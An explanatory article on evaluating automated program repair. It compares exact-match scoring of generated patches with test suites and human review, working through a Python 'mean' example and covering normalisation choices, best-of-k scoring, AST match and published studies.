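# Exact-match scoring of generated code patches, compared with tests and human judgement

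## What is scored, and the three ways to decide whether a fix is right

A bug is a fault in a program's source code that makes the program crash or return a wrong result. A programmer fixes it by editing the code, and the set of edits is called a patch. Programmers usually read a patch as a diff, which marks each removed line with a minus sign and each added line with a plus sign, and shows a few unchanged lines around them for context. The programmer records the finished patch in the project's history as a commit, with a short message about its purpose. Many projects also have a test suite, a collection of small checks that run parts of the program on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones.

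Automated program repair is the field that tries to have software write patches. *A Survey of Learning-based Automated Program Repair* (Zhang, Fang and colleagues, 2023) defines the task formally. A repair tool receives a faulty program P, a specification S that P violates, a set of permitted edit operations and a maximum edit distance ε. It must use those operations to turn P into a variant P′ that satisfies S and differs from P by no more than ε. The limit reflects an assumption that experienced programmers write almost correct code, so small changes repair most bugs. If ε is 0, the tool can only check whether P already satisfies S, and with no limit it can write a new program. Most tools use the test suite as S. They find suspicious lines, generate candidate patches for them and run the tests on each candidate.

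Repair tools that learn from data treat repair as translation, as Zhang and colleagues describe, with faulty code as the source language and fixed code as the target. Models are trained to give a high probability to the developer's fix, one token (a word or symbol of code) at a time. This doesn't require running the program, and it suggests an obvious score, exact match (EM), which also compares the model's output with the developer's fix. A candidate patch passes only if its text equals the text of the developer's patch, usually after the scorer has removed differences such as spacing or comments. Papers report the percentage of cases that pass, which *Adapting Knowledge Prompt Tuning for Enhanced Automated Program Repair* (2025) calls the EM rate. This percentage is easy to compute but harder to interpret, because many bugs have more than one right fix.

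### Where reference patches come from

The reference patch, also called the ground-truth, oracle or golden patch, is the developer's own fix. Researchers usually mine reference patches from the histories of public projects instead of writing them.

Tufano, Watson and colleagues (2019), in *An Empirical Study on Learning Bug-Fixing Patches in the Wild*, did this on a large scale. They searched GitHub for commits between March 2011 and October 2017 whose message contained "fix" or "solve" together with "bug", "issue", "problem" or "error". The search returned 10,056,052 commits. Two of the researchers read a sample of 384 and judged that 97.6% really were bug fixes. The team then excluded non-Java files, newly created files, and commits that changed more than five Java files. From the remaining 787,178 fixes, they extracted about 2.3 million pairs of faulty and fixed methods (a method is Java's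 version of a function). Each pair counts as a separate bug, even where one fix changed several methods. They wanted the model to produce a method identical to the developer's.

The 97.6% doesn't account for fixes that a keyword search misses. In *Labelling Bug-Fixing Commits with Local Open-Weight Language Models*, König, Goldenits and colleagues (2026) tested a keyword rule of this type on manually validated Java fixes, and it found fewer than half of them. They report that the alternatives also have problems, because the old benchmark collections need careful cleaning, links from commits to bug reports are incomplete, and many reports filed as bugs describe other kinds of work.

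Leaving a fix out of a benchmark harms scoring less than including a messy one. Developers often bundle a fix with renaming, tidying or a new feature, and a model would have to reproduce all of that to get an exact match. *PATCHEVAL* (Wei, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of 1,000 publicly catalogued vulnerabilities, which are bugs that an attacker can exploit. To remove such unrelated changes, four security researchers cut each reference patch by hand to the lines that remove the vulnerability. Eight senior experts then reviewed the patches and found that 103 still needed revision. *Defects4C* (2025), a benchmark of C and C++ bugs, relies more on filtering and less on editing. It keeps a commit only if the commit changes a single function and comes with a test that validates the fix. People then confirm both the fix and the test.

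### Six candidates for one bug

Take a Python function that computes an average:

```python
def mean(xs):
    return sum(xs) / len(xs)
```

On an empty sequence the length is zero, and Python stops with a division error. Suppose the bug report asks for 0 in that case, for lists and for tuples (Python's unchangeable sequences) alike. The developer commits this reference patch:

```diff
 def mean(xs):
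+    if not xs:
+        return 0
     return sum(xs) / len(xs)
```

In Python, `not xs` is true for an empty list or tuple. The project has two tests, `mean([]) == 0` and `mean([2, 4]) == 3`. A model has produced six candidate patches that need to be scored.

One way to judge a candidate patch is to compare its text with the reference. Another is to apply it and run the tests. A candidate that passes them all is called plausible, whether or not it is right. A third, slower way is to have a careful, informed person read the patch. That reader judges it correct if it fixes the reported fault and breaks nothing.

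| | Candidate | Exact match | Tests | Careful reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | `if not xs: return 0` (identical to the reference) | accept | accept | accept |
| B | `if len(xs) == 0: return 0` | reject | accept | accept |
| C | `return sum(xs) / len(xs) if xs else 0` | reject | accept | accept |
| D | `if xs == []: return 0` | reject | accept | reject |
| E | `try: return sum(xs) / len(xs)`, then `except Exception: return 0` | reject | accept | reject |
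| F | the original code, unchanged | reject | reject | reject |

Candidate D still crashes on `mean(())`, because Python does not treat an empty tuple as equal to an empty list, so the call still reaches the division. Candidate E is worse because it breaks something that worked. A call such as `mean(["2", "4"])` used to stop with a type error, but now it returns 0, which looks like an ordinary result and gets used in the next calculation. Neither test includes a tuple or a list of strings, so both candidates pass.

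The same six candidates therefore score 17% by exact match, 83% by tests and 50% by reading.

Published studies mostly combine running tests with reading patches. In *From Guessing to Seeing* (2026), for example, two authors read the plausible patches. They counted a patch as correct if it was identical to the developer's apart from formatting, or if it was semantically equivalent and caused no evident regression. They did not count a patch as correct if they still disagreed after discussing it.

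### False positives, false negatives, precision and recall

To compare the cheap methods, take the careful reader's verdict as the standard. A false negative is then a correct patch that the method counts as a failure, and a false positive is an incorrect patch that it counts as a success. Two ratios summarise the errors:

precision = correct patches accepted ÷ all patches accepted

recall = correct patches accepted ÷ all correct patches

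Precision falls with every false positive, recall with every false negative. For the six candidates:

| Method | Accepts | False positives | False negatives | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | A | none | B, C | 1/1 = 100% | 1/3 = 33% |
| Tests | A, B, C, D, E | D, E | none | 3/5 = 60% | 3/3 = 100% |

Program repair papers often report the precision of tests. *From Empirical Evaluation to Context-Aware Enhancement* (2025) defines precision as the number of correct patches divided by the number of plausible ones, which for `mean` gives the same 3/5. Papers report recall less often because it takes more work to measure. To find false negatives, somebody has to read the rejected patches as well, and in most protocols people read only the plausible ones.

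The two figures of 100% in the table are partly due to the tidy example. Exact match reaches 100% precision because the reference is correct, but mined references are sometimes wrong. The tests reach 100% recall because they require nothing beyond the bug report. A third test that required the printed result to be exactly "0" would reject a patch that returned 0.0, which few readers would consider wrong.

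OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark that gives a model a coding task from a real project and scores the result by running tests. The auditors estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken. Some tests enforced details that the task description never mentioned, so working solutions failed, and others covered so little of the requested behaviour that incomplete fixes passed. This happens partly because developers write the tests in a commit to check their own change, without other people's solutions in mind.

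### Correct is not the same as mergeable

A patch is mergeable if a project maintainer, someone who decides what enters the code, would accept it. This requires acceptable style and design as well as correctness. Candidate C is correct, but a maintainer who likes special cases at the top of a function may send it back. A maintainer could also object to the reference because it returns 0 for empty data, whereas the `mean` function in Python's statistics module raises an error.

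*Many SWE-bench Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), by the evaluation group METR, measured the difference between test results and human judgement. Four maintainers from three open-source projects reviewed 296 patches by AI agents from 2024 and 2025, drawn from a benchmark that scores by tests. METR mixed in 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged, and the maintainers accepted only 68% of them. Even after adjusting for this inconsistency, METR found that roughly half of the test-passing patches would not have been merged.

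Some of the gap between test results and maintainers' decisions comes from incorrect patches that passed the tests. Maintainers gave one of three main reasons for rejecting a patch: it failed at its core task, it broke other code, or its code was of poor quality. Patches rejected for either of the first two reasons are incorrect, but those rejected for poor quality may still be correct. Anyone scoring patches should decide beforehand whether reviewers will judge if a patch is correct or if they would merge it. Reviewers who judge whether they would merge it will reject correct patches, which makes every automatic method look less precise.

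### Why no program can settle the matter

Two patches are semantically equivalent if the patched programs behave the same on every valid input. No program can decide this for every pair of patches, so automatically checking candidates against the reference cannot fully replace human readers.

A short proof uses `mean`. Suppose a checker could take any two programs and always report, correctly and in finite time, whether they were equivalent. Pick any program Q and any input i. Now write a seventh candidate that first runs Q on i, discards the result, and then runs the reference code. If Q finishes on i, this candidate returns exactly what the reference returns. If Q runs forever, so does the candidate, and it therefore differs from the reference. The checker's answer would therefore reveal whether Q finishes on i. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can decide this for all programs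 and inputs, so the checker cannot exist.

Rice's theorem, from the early 1950s, extends the result to every property of a program's behaviour that some programs have and others lack. *LLMs versus the Halting Problem* (2026) lists program equivalence and memory safety among the properties the theorem covers. The theorem rules out only a universal checker. A programmer can still prove in a minute that A and B behave alike on lists and tuples.

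The reference and candidate B can behave differently on inputs other than lists and tuples. For example, NumPy, a widely used Python library for numerical work, has its own array type, which raises an error when code treats an array of several elements as a single true-or-false value. The reference does this in `if not xs`, so it crashes on such an array, while candidate B works. Whether the two are equivalent depends on whether arrays are valid inputs, which the code doesn't specify. Ugare and Chandra (2026) make the same point in *Agentic Code Reasoning* about a field that holds a year, which the developer may assume only ever contains positive integers without writing this down.

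Equivalence is also stricter than correctness. A patch that returned 0.0 for an empty list would not be strictly equivalent to the reference, which returns 0, because 0 is an integer in Python and 0.0 is a float. It would still be a good fix, perhaps a slightly better one, because the function returns a float in every other case.

Ugare and Chandra replace the undecidable question with a decidable one. They call two patches "equivalent modulo tests" if the same tests in the project's suite pass and fail for both. By this definition, candidates A to E are all equivalent even though D and E are faulty, so the definition's reliability depends on the quality of the tests.

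Reading a patch can also lead to the wrong verdict. In one of their examples, from the web framework Django, two patches were meant to print a year with two digits. One called `format(self.data.year, "04d")` and kept the last two characters; the other computed the year modulo 100. Anyone who knows Python's built-in `format` would expect the same output from both, but the file defines its own `format`, which expects a date rather than a number, so the first patch crashes. A reader who looked only at the diff would miss this. Wei and colleagues object to human review as subjective and inconsistent, and *Exploring Generalizable Automated Program Repair with Large Language Models* (2025) treats it as infeasible at scale and uses tests instead. Exact match, tests and human judgement are therefore all proxies for correctness. Careful reading serves as the standard because a person can consider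 the bug report, the surrounding code and the likely inputs together, but its reliability depends on how careful the reader is.

### Why people still use exact match

Exact match takes almost no effort. It compares two strings, gives the same answer every time, and does not require the project to compile or even to still exist. Running tests requires a working copy of the project, and *PATCHEVAL* shows how much work that can take. Of its 1,000 vulnerabilities, 442 had a public proof of concept, a test that triggers the flaw. Wei and colleagues allowed two hours for each and got 192 to run. They tried to write one from scratch for each of the other 558, with the same time limit, and succeeded 38 times. This gave them a runnable check for 230 vulnerabilities. For the remaining 770, a scorer can compare the candidate patch with the reference or ask a human or machine judge to read it.

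Vulnerability repair is one of the areas where exact match was still in use in 2025 and 2026. Many of its datasets store single functions without the project types and helper functions they depend on, so the code does not compile by itself. *AgenticRepair* (2026) names CVEfixes, Big-Vul and DiverseVul as collections of isolated snippets that rely on matching the exact patch, and criticises the practice for penalising correct repairs that look different. Nepal, Aryal and colleagues (2026), in *Metrics Failure in LLM-Based Code Vulnerability Repair*, say exact match persists because building a test harness for each of thousands of such functions is not currently practical. They also point to VulRepair, an earlier repair model whose headline result was its rate of "perfect prediction", another name for exact match. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *VulKey*, chose exact match as their main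 measure on 435 C and C++ vulnerabilities. They note that a vulnerability often comes without a failing test, and that when there is one, it tends to be a complicated exploit tied to a particular environment.

Exact match is also used in code review, where a model has to revise a proposed change in response to a reviewer's comment. *Automating Code Review* (2025), a review of the literature, found that the most common measure for this task was strict accuracy, which requires every token to match the developer's revision. One reason is the size of the datasets. *A Survey of Code Review Benchmarks and Evaluation Practices* (2026) includes a dataset of 630,858 Java methods scored by exact match, and setting up a build for each method would be impractical. A better reason is that reviewers often ask for changes that don't affect the program's behaviour, such as a clearer variable name or a tidier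 loop. The tests pass before and after these changes, so they cannot show whether the model did what the reviewer wanted.

Two studies from the summer of 2026 use the score indirectly, to measure review comments. In *Improving LLM-Based Go Code Review through Issue-List Generation and Context Augmentation* (2026), a fixed model revises the code according to each generated comment, and the number of exact matches over 1,438 cases shows how often the comment led to the same revision as the human reviewer's. *Balancing Usefulness and Naturalness* (2026) reports the benefit of its cleaned-up review comments partly as a rise in exact matches from 408 to 463. The same strict rule applies to both sides of the comparison, so false negatives distort the result only if they affect one side more than the other. When the percentage is used to estimate the share of good fixes, however, every false negative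 lowers the estimate. Maddila, Ghorbani and colleagues (2025) used exact match to test a system at Meta before release. In *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale*, they described it as "extremely restrictive" and treated it as a lower bound.

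## How to compute an exact-match score

To compute an exact-match score, the scorer needs a set of bugs, a candidate patch and a reference patch for each, and a normalising function N that removes the differences that should not count. Then

EM = bugs for which N(candidate) = N(reference) ÷ all bugs

Two people can apply this formula to the same model outputs and get different percentages if they pass different text to N, define N to remove different things, or allow the model a different number of attempts.

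### The unit compared

Models return fixes in several forms. Silva, Fang and Monperrus (2023), in *RepairLLaMA*, trained a model on four of them: the whole fixed function, only the replaced chunk of code, a diff with three lines of context, and a diff with one. The scorer can compare a different form from the one the model wrote by applying the patch to the original file and extracting the part it needs from the result.

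The changed lines alone are the smallest unit, and a risky one, because they carry no position. Suppose a candidate adds the two lines of the `mean` reference in the wrong place:

```python
def mean(xs):
    return sum(xs) / len(xs)
    if not xs:
        return 0
```

The added lines are identical to the developer's, but Python never runs them, so `mean([])` still crashes. Comparing whole functions rejects this candidate.

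A diff records positions, but a model that writes its own diff can miscount the line numbers or miscopy a context line, and a good edit then fails because of that error. Two valid diffs can also describe the same edit differently, for instance when a new block ends with the same closing brace as the block before it. It is safer to apply the patch and compare the resulting code.

Comparing functions and comparing whole files can give different results when part of the fix lies outside the function. If the fix needs a new import at the top of the file, a function-level comparison accepts a candidate that lacks the import. A file-level comparison rejects that candidate, but it also rejects one that contains the right fix and a cleanup of an unrelated line elsewhere.

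A fix that changes code in several places can also count as one item or several. Tufano and colleagues count each method separately. Cai and Jiang, in *Adapting Knowledge Prompt Tuning for Enhanced Automated Program Repair*, count each hunk (an unbroken run of changed lines) because their models accept only short inputs. A model that matches two hunks of a three-hunk fix scores 67% by hunk and 0% by fix. A model that matched each hunk half the time, independently of the others, would match all three one time in eight.

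### Normalisation

Silva and colleagues' definition of exact match in *RepairLLaMA* has no normalisation at all: spaces and formatting must agree too. Li, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *ComBench*, a benchmark of 200 C and C++ programs that fail to compile, remove whitespace and comments first. Other scorers also replace variable names with numbered placeholders, so that the first variable in each text becomes `VAR_1`. Candidates B to F from the `mean` example fail under all three rules. Four new candidates, all close to the reference, show where the rules differ:

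| | Candidate | Raw text | Whitespace and comments removed | Variables numbered as well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G | guard on one line: `if not xs: return 0` | reject | accept | accept |
| H | reference plus the comment `# no data` | reject | accept | accept |
| I | parameter renamed to `values` throughout | reject | reject | accept |
| J | last `return` indented so that it falls under the `if` | reject | accept | accept |

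G and H are correct, and rejecting them serves no purpose. J is broken because its last line is inside the `if`, so the function returns nothing for any list that contains numbers. Indentation affects what a Python program does, but removing all whitespace makes J an exact match. The same rule does little harm in C++, where braces mark the blocks, although it still treats strings that differ only in their spaces as identical.

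A compromise is to compare tokens instead of characters, which ignores the difference between `len(xs)==0` and `len(xs) == 0`. Python's tokeniser also produces a token at the start and end of each indented block, so comparing its output correctly rejects J, but it also rejects G. The scorer must split both texts in the same way. Some datasets store code as tokens without the original spacing, and a model that writes ordinary code would otherwise fail every comparison with them.

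Ignoring letter case makes sense for English answers but rarely for code. In Python, `None` is a value and `none` is an undefined name, so a candidate that contains `none` instead of `None` crashes.

Placeholders need the most care. Candidate I works for most callers but breaks those that use `mean(xs=[2, 4])`. A worse error occurs when a scorer numbers the variables separately in each text and compares only the changed lines. `return a - b` and `return b - a` then both become `return VAR_1 - VAR_2`, so a candidate that subtracts in the wrong order counts as a match. To prevent this, the scorer has to number the variables once, in the faulty code, and use that numbering for both the candidate and the reference.

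### Equality, containment and several references

*ComBench* replaces the equality test in the formula with containment. A candidate is an exact match if the developer's diff contains the candidate's entire diff, so a model can leave out edits that the developer made in the same patch. This is sensible when reference patches bundle several changes, but it can also accept incomplete fixes. On the encryption library OpenSSL, one model has five exact matches but only four patches that people judged semantically correct, so either an exact match was wrong or people misjudged a correct patch.

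The containment rule doesn't transfer easily to other benchmarks. Candidate F changes nothing, so its diff is empty, and every reference diff contains an empty diff. *ComBench* avoids this problem because it counts only patches that compile, and its unrepaired programs don't compile. But the faulty `mean` runs without error unless it is passed an empty list, so containment would count F as an exact match.

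A safer way to relax the rule is to keep equality but add references, so that a candidate passes if it equals any of them. Adding B as a second reference raises the score for the six original candidates from 1/6 to 2/6, and adding C as a third raises it to 3/6, the same as the careful reader's score. Mined datasets have one reference per bug because the developer committed one fix, so somebody has to write or check the others. If these come from one model's correct answers, they favour that model and closely related models in later comparisons.

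### One attempt or the best of k

Many repair tools propose a list of patches for each bug. The usual score for a list is

EM@k = bugs with at least one match among k candidates ÷ all bugs

Some models produce a ranked list, and the scorer looks at the first k entries. Others draw each candidate at random, so the result depends on luck. A steadier method is to draw m candidates, count the s that match, and compute the chance that a random selection of k would include a match:

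1 − C(m − s, k) ÷ C(m, k)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The scorer averages this value over all bugs. For the six `mean` candidates, m is 6 and s is 1, which gives 17% for k = 1, 50% for k = 3 and 100% for k = 6. *RepairBench* (Silva and Monperrus, 2024), a leaderboard for program repair, uses an estimator of this kind with ten samples per bug, though it reports only k = 1. For k = 1, the estimator is the share of samples that succeed, which varies less than the result of a single draw.

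### Fifty candidates per bug

Early work by Tufano and colleagues shows how much k can matter. After mining their 2.3 million pairs of faulty and fixed methods, they removed comments and replaced names and values with placeholders such as `VAR_1`, `METHOD_1` and `INT_1`. They left 272 very common names and values, such as `i`, `size` and `0`, unchanged. The resulting vocabulary of about 430 tokens was small enough for the translation models of the time.

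They built the list of placeholders from the faulty method and used it for the fixed one too, so a program can turn the model's output back into real names. This avoids the confusion between `a - b` and `b - a`. They discarded any pair whose fix introduced a name that was neither in the faulty method nor among the 272, because its placeholder couldn't be translated back. They also dropped methods longer than 100 tokens. That left 58,350 short methods (up to 50 tokens) and 65,455 medium ones, about 5% of the pairs they had mined, and their scores apply only to fixes of this kind.

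They trained a recurrent neural network, a type of model that processes text one token at a time, on 80% of each set and tested it on 10%. They used beam search to generate several candidates for each bug. At each step, the program extends its current partial outputs by one token in every possible way and keeps the k most probable results. They counted a bug as fixed if any of the k finished outputs was identical to the developer's method in placeholder form, and called this a "perfect prediction".

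| Candidates per bug | Short methods | Medium methods |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.22% | 3.22% |
| 5 | 27.33% | 13.12% |
| 15 | 40.37% | 20.25% |
| 50 | 50.16% | 28.55% |

Every row uses the same model. For half of the short bugs, the developer's fix was somewhere in a list of fifty candidates. But a tool that has to change the code must choose one candidate, and EM@50 uses the reference patch to make that choice, which isn't possible for a new bug because nobody has the reference yet. The test set had 5,835 short bugs, so fifty candidates for each makes 291,750 patches, of which 2,927 (1%) matched the reference. The model's first choice matched 9% of the time.

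Tufano and colleagues acknowledge that in practice someone would still have to test the candidates. The score at a large k is informative if a good filter follows, because it is the upper limit on the share of reference fixes the filter could find, but it measures little of the model's own ranking ability. When they tried the short-method model on CodRep, a collection of fixes from other studies, EM@50 fell by roughly half, to 26.66%, while EM@1 fell by more than three quarters, to 2.14%.

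A comparison between tools needs the same k for each, or at least a mismatch that disadvantages the tool under study. In *STEAM*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2023) built a system in which copies of ChatGPT act as a tester, a developer and a reviewer. They allowed it one final answer per bug and allowed the older tools ten, citing a finding that most developers will look at no more than ten patches. On 1,000 bugs from the Bugs.jar benchmark, their system matched 180 developer fixes and the best older tool matched 168. This lead is more convincing because the older tools had more attempts. The system's single answer may follow up to three rounds of criticism and redrafting, but it still counts as one attempt because the system chooses it without seeing the reference.

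### How exact match became a standard column

Other researchers reused the Tufano data and its exact-match score. *CodeBLEU* (2020) proposed a new measure of code similarity, tried it on the two Tufano datasets, and noted that earlier work had used either "perfect accuracy", meaning exact match, or BLEU, a machine-translation measure of overlapping word sequences. Five months later, Lu, Huang and colleagues (2021) introduced *CodeXGLUE*, a collection of ten programming tasks with a common platform for comparing models. They adopted both datasets for code repair, including the placeholders, and used exact-match accuracy as the overall score, alongside BLEU and CodeBLEU.

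The best model tested, CodeBERT, matched 16.4% of the short methods and 5.2% of the medium ones. A baseline that returned the faulty code unchanged scored zero on both. The overall figure, 10.8%, is the unweighted average of the two percentages. Pooling all 12,380 test methods would give about 10.5%, because the medium set is larger. The difference is small here, but it could change the order of models with similar scores.

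Later papers continued to report exact match. *Model-Agnostic Syntactical Information for Pre-Trained Programming Language Models* (2023) follows *CodeXGLUE* in reporting BLEU and accuracy together, on the grounds that either alone can mislead. It describes accuracy as the proportion of samples that the model fixed correctly, and a newcomer would probably not realise that this means exact match. *Previously on... Automating Code Review* (2025) still relies mainly on exact matches and BLEU to compare models that revise code after a review, and presents even 12% exact matches as a considerable result.

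The placeholders stayed in the data too, although newer models can handle ordinary names. In tests with small training sets, Cai and Jiang got no more than 2.56% exact matches on a sample of this dataset, against 57.29% on a set of simple one-statement Java bugs. They suspect that names such as `VAR_1` remove clues about what the code is for. The bugs also differ, so the placeholders can't explain the whole gap. Still, placeholders in the model's input change the task, whereas placeholders the scorer adds afterwards affect only the comparison.

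### AST match

A scorer can avoid most whitespace problems by comparing structure instead of text. A parser, the part of a compiler that reads source code, turns a program into an abstract syntax tree (AST). In the tree for the `mean` reference, an "if" node has two branches, a "not" node above the variable `xs` and a "return" node above the number 0. The tree leaves out layout and comments, and Python's parser also leaves out redundant parentheses. AST match counts a candidate as right if its tree is the same as the reference's.

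Of the new candidates, AST match accepts G and H and rejects I and J. It still rejects B, because comparing `len(xs)` with 0 produces a different syntax tree from `not xs`. The scorer usually has to parse the whole function, since a few changed lines may not parse on their own.

Silva and colleagues set out the clearest scale of verdicts, with AST match as one of four levels. Here they are from strictest to loosest, with the verdicts for candidates A to H:

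| Level | A patch counts if | Who or what decides | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | its text is identical to the reference, spaces included | text comparison | A |
| AST match | its syntax tree is the same | parser and tree comparison | A, G, H |
| Semantic match | an expert judges it equivalent | two authors separately, a third if they disagree | A, B, C, G, H |
| Plausible | it passes all the tests | test suite | A to E, G, H |

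The two authors read only plausible patches that had not already matched by text or tree, which kept the manual work down.

The gain from AST match depends on the model. With ten candidates per bug on Defects4J, a benchmark of real Java bugs, it raised the count from 52 to 70 for a model without repair training, but only from 124 to 125 for the version that Silva and colleagues had trained on developers' fixes. The trained model had probably learned the developers' formatting too. For Cai and Jiang's trained models, comparing trees instead of text also added little, at most 1.6 percentage points on any of their six datasets. Scoring a general-purpose model by raw text is therefore likely to reject some good patches because of layout alone.

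Silva and Monperrus reported both AST match and the share of plausible patches in their 2024 leaderboard, and ranked models by plausible patches. Gemini 1.5 Pro led on AST match with 12.5%, against 11.7% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but Claude led on plausible patches with 39.1%, against 28.2% for Gemini.

Papers use the names of these measures inconsistently. Cai and Jiang call a patch "syntactically correct" if its syntax tree matches the reference's, but Tufano and colleagues use the same words for any output that a parser can read. Cai and Jiang shorten the term to SC, which stands for semantic correctness in *ComBench*.

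### What to report

Some outputs can't be compared with the reference patch. For example, the model may return an explanation without code, or a diff that doesn't apply to the file. Papers handle these cases differently, which affects the score. Silva and Monperrus take the first block of code in the answer, so a model that quotes the faulty function before giving its fix would fail. Li and colleagues let the model try once more if its patch doesn't apply, which can raise the score but not lower it.

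The denominator should include failed outputs, such as patches that don't apply. If 20 of 100 patches don't apply and 16 of the other 80 match, the score is 16%. Excluding the 20 would raise the score to 20% and reward a model for producing failed outputs on hard bugs. A report should also give the number of failures separately, because a high number often points to a fault in the prompt or the scoring script.

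A reader can reproduce the score if the report gives every choice along with the number, and the raw outputs and scoring script are public. One sentence can hold most of it:

> EM@1 was 16% (16 of 100 bugs, one reference each). We applied each patch, removed comments and trailing spaces from the changed functions, and required every changed function to match the developer's version exactly. The model had one attempt per bug at temperature 0. We counted the 20 patches that did not apply as failures.

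## Correct patches that exact match rejects

For the `mean` bug, exact match rejects two correct candidates. B tests `len(xs) == 0` where the reference tests `not xs`, and C moves the test into the `return` line. Exact match would still reject both under a looser normalisation, because their syntax trees also differ from the reference's. How much this distorts a score depends on how often correct fixes differ in form from the developer's, and on whether that rate is the same for every model.

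### Five ways to write the same fix

Many patches add a check before a risky operation, and programmers can write the same check in many ways. *SoK* (2025), an overview of vulnerability repair, has an example from binutils, a set of tools for handling compiled programs. The fix has to raise an error when a length is too large:

```c
if (bytes > sizeof(val))     /* developer */
if (!(bytes <= 8))           /* repair tool VulnFix */
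```

Here `sizeof(val)` is 8, the size of the variable `val` in bytes, so both conditions are true for the same values of `bytes`. That depends on the type of `val` and on `bytes` being a whole number, and neither fact appears in the changed line. With floating-point numbers, the conditions would disagree on NaN, the special value for an undefined result, because `NaN > 8` and `NaN <= 8` are both false.

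A patch can also get the same value through a different call. Liu, Bissyandé and colleagues (2020), in *On the Efficiency of Test Suite based Program Repair*, give this pair:

```java
return availableLocaleList().contains(locale);    // developer
return cAvailableLocaleList.contains(locale);     // repair tool
```

The developer's patch calls a method that returns a list, and the tool's patch reads the stored list directly. Both patches get the same list as long as the program has already filled it.

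The same edit can go in a different place. In a method that adds two complex numbers, the developer inserted a check for NaN below an existing line, and the repair tool CapGen inserted it above:

```java
public Complex add(Complex rhs) {
    // CapGen puts the NaN check here
    checkNotNull(rhs);
    // the developer puts it here
```

*How Different Is It Between Machine-Generated and Developer-Provided Patches?* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2019) counts the two patches as equivalent, because the line in between only raises an error if `rhs` is null, Java's value for "no object". They aren't strictly equivalent, because if the first number is NaN and `rhs` is null, CapGen's version returns NaN without reaching the line that should raise the error. Most readers would probably call null an invalid input here and accept the patch.

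Moving an edit by one line can also make it incorrect. For another Java bug, CapGen produced three patches that each insert the statement `next(pos)`. One is identical to the developer's patch, which puts the statement inside an `if` block. The other two put it one and two lines higher, outside the block, which makes the program run out of memory on some inputs. *Automated Patch Assessment for Program Repair at Scale* (2019) reports that the CapGen researchers had labelled these two correct as well, but later agreed that they were wrong.

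Some patches write out code that the developer got from a helper function:

```java
setElitismRate(elitismRate);               // developer

if (elitismRate > 1.0) { throw ...; }      // repair tool ACS
if (elitismRate < 0.0) { throw ...; }
```

The helper checks that the rate lies between 0 and 1 and then stores it. ACS copies the checks, and an existing line stores the rate.

Names are the last and simplest difference. One candidate stores the length of a list in `n`, another in `count`. Numbering the variables takes care of that, but it doesn't touch the text of an error message. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SeCuRepair*, show two fixes for a crash in the machine-learning library TensorFlow:

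```cpp
if (descr->fields == nullptr) {            // developer
  return errors::Internal("Unexpected numpy data type"); }

if (!descr->fields) {                      // their model
  return errors::Internal("Invalid numpy type descriptor"); }
```

The condition and the message both differ, so a scorer who normalised only one would still reject the patch. Real patches often combine several such differences.

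### Ten rules for accepting a different patch

People who label patches by hand routinely accept differences like these, usually without recording why. Liu and colleagues wanted their labels for 16 Java repair tools to be reproducible, so they examined the patches that the researchers behind six tools had published as correct and identified which differences those researchers had accepted. Their paper lists ten rules based on these differences, and more are online. In their study, a patch that passes the tests counts as correct only if it is identical to the developer's patch, apart from layout and comments, or falls under one of the rules.

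The table shortens their examples. The last column adds the conditions the surrounding code must meet for the two versions to behave the same way.

| | Difference | Developer's version | Tool's version | Same behaviour if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | another source for the same value | `availableLocaleList()` | `cAvailableLocaleList` | the stored list is already filled |
| R2 | same error, other message | error with a message | error without one | nothing reads the message |
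| R3 | other way to create a starting value | `str = ""` | `str = new String()` | nothing tests whether two strings are the same object |
| R4 | `if` for a conditional expression | `c[i] = a[i] == null ? null : a[i].getClass()` | `if (a[i] == null) continue;` then `c[i] = a[i].getClass()` | `c` starts out full of nulls |
| R5 | helper written out | `setElitismRate(r)` | two range checks | the helper does nothing else that matters |
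| R6 | corrected value under another name | calculates with `v` instead of `value` | stores the corrected number in `value` | no later line needs the old `value` |
| R7 | condition split into cases | `x > 0.0` | `x >= 0.0 && !(x == 0.0)` | always |
| R8 | leftover code | deletes a check and the flag it used | deletes the check, leaves the flag's declaration | nothing reads the flag |
| R9 | early return | `return a && !b && !c` | `if (c) return false;` then `return a && !b` | nothing between the two lines has other effects |
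| R10 | more null checks | skips an entry if either of two values is null | skips it under two further conditions too | the extra skipped entries don't affect the result |

Only R7 holds regardless of what the rest of the program does. For the other nine rules, someone has to look beyond the diff, so a scoring script can't apply them by search and replace. Some of them also allow a real change in behaviour. Under R2, for example, a program that shows its error messages to users will show different ones. Liu and colleagues therefore call the relation semantic similarity, and they say that the rules don't cover every case of similarity or correctness. A correct patch that differs in a way the ten rules don't cover would still fail.

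### How often correct patches differ

Wang and colleagues counted how many correct patches exact match would have missed for ten Java repair tools from before the era of large language models. They used Defects4J, which then had 395 bugs from six projects, and collected 185 patches that the tools' authors had labelled correct. An earlier study had already checked 11 of these and found two wrong, which left 174 to check.

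The researchers recruited 27 third-year undergraduates who had taken several Java courses and split them into nine groups of three. Each student had two hours to judge whether 19 or 20 tool-generated patches were equivalent to the developers' patches. For each one, they saw both patches, the faulty program, the test files and details of the failing test. All three students in a group agreed on 153 patches and called 151 of them correct. A majority decided another 20 and called 16 correct. The researchers removed the six patches that a majority had rejected and, after discussion, kept one on which the students reached no majority. The final set had 177 correct patches.

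They then sorted the patches by whether the tool had edited the same place as the developer and whether it had made the same edit:

| | Same edit | Different edit |
|---|---|---|
| Same place | 132 | 33 |
| Different place | 2 | 10 |

Exact match would accept 132 of the 177 correct patches and reject the other 45 (25.4%). Of those 45, 27 differ from the developer's patch in a condition and 11 in a method call.

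Closure-115 (bug 115 of the Closure compiler, which optimises JavaScript) is one of the 33. The developer deleted an `if` statement. The repair tool SimFix kept it but changed its condition to one that begins with `cArg==null`. `cArg` can't be null at that point, so the condition is always false and the program behaves as if the statement had been deleted. A maintainer might well object to the dead code, but the patch fixes the bug.

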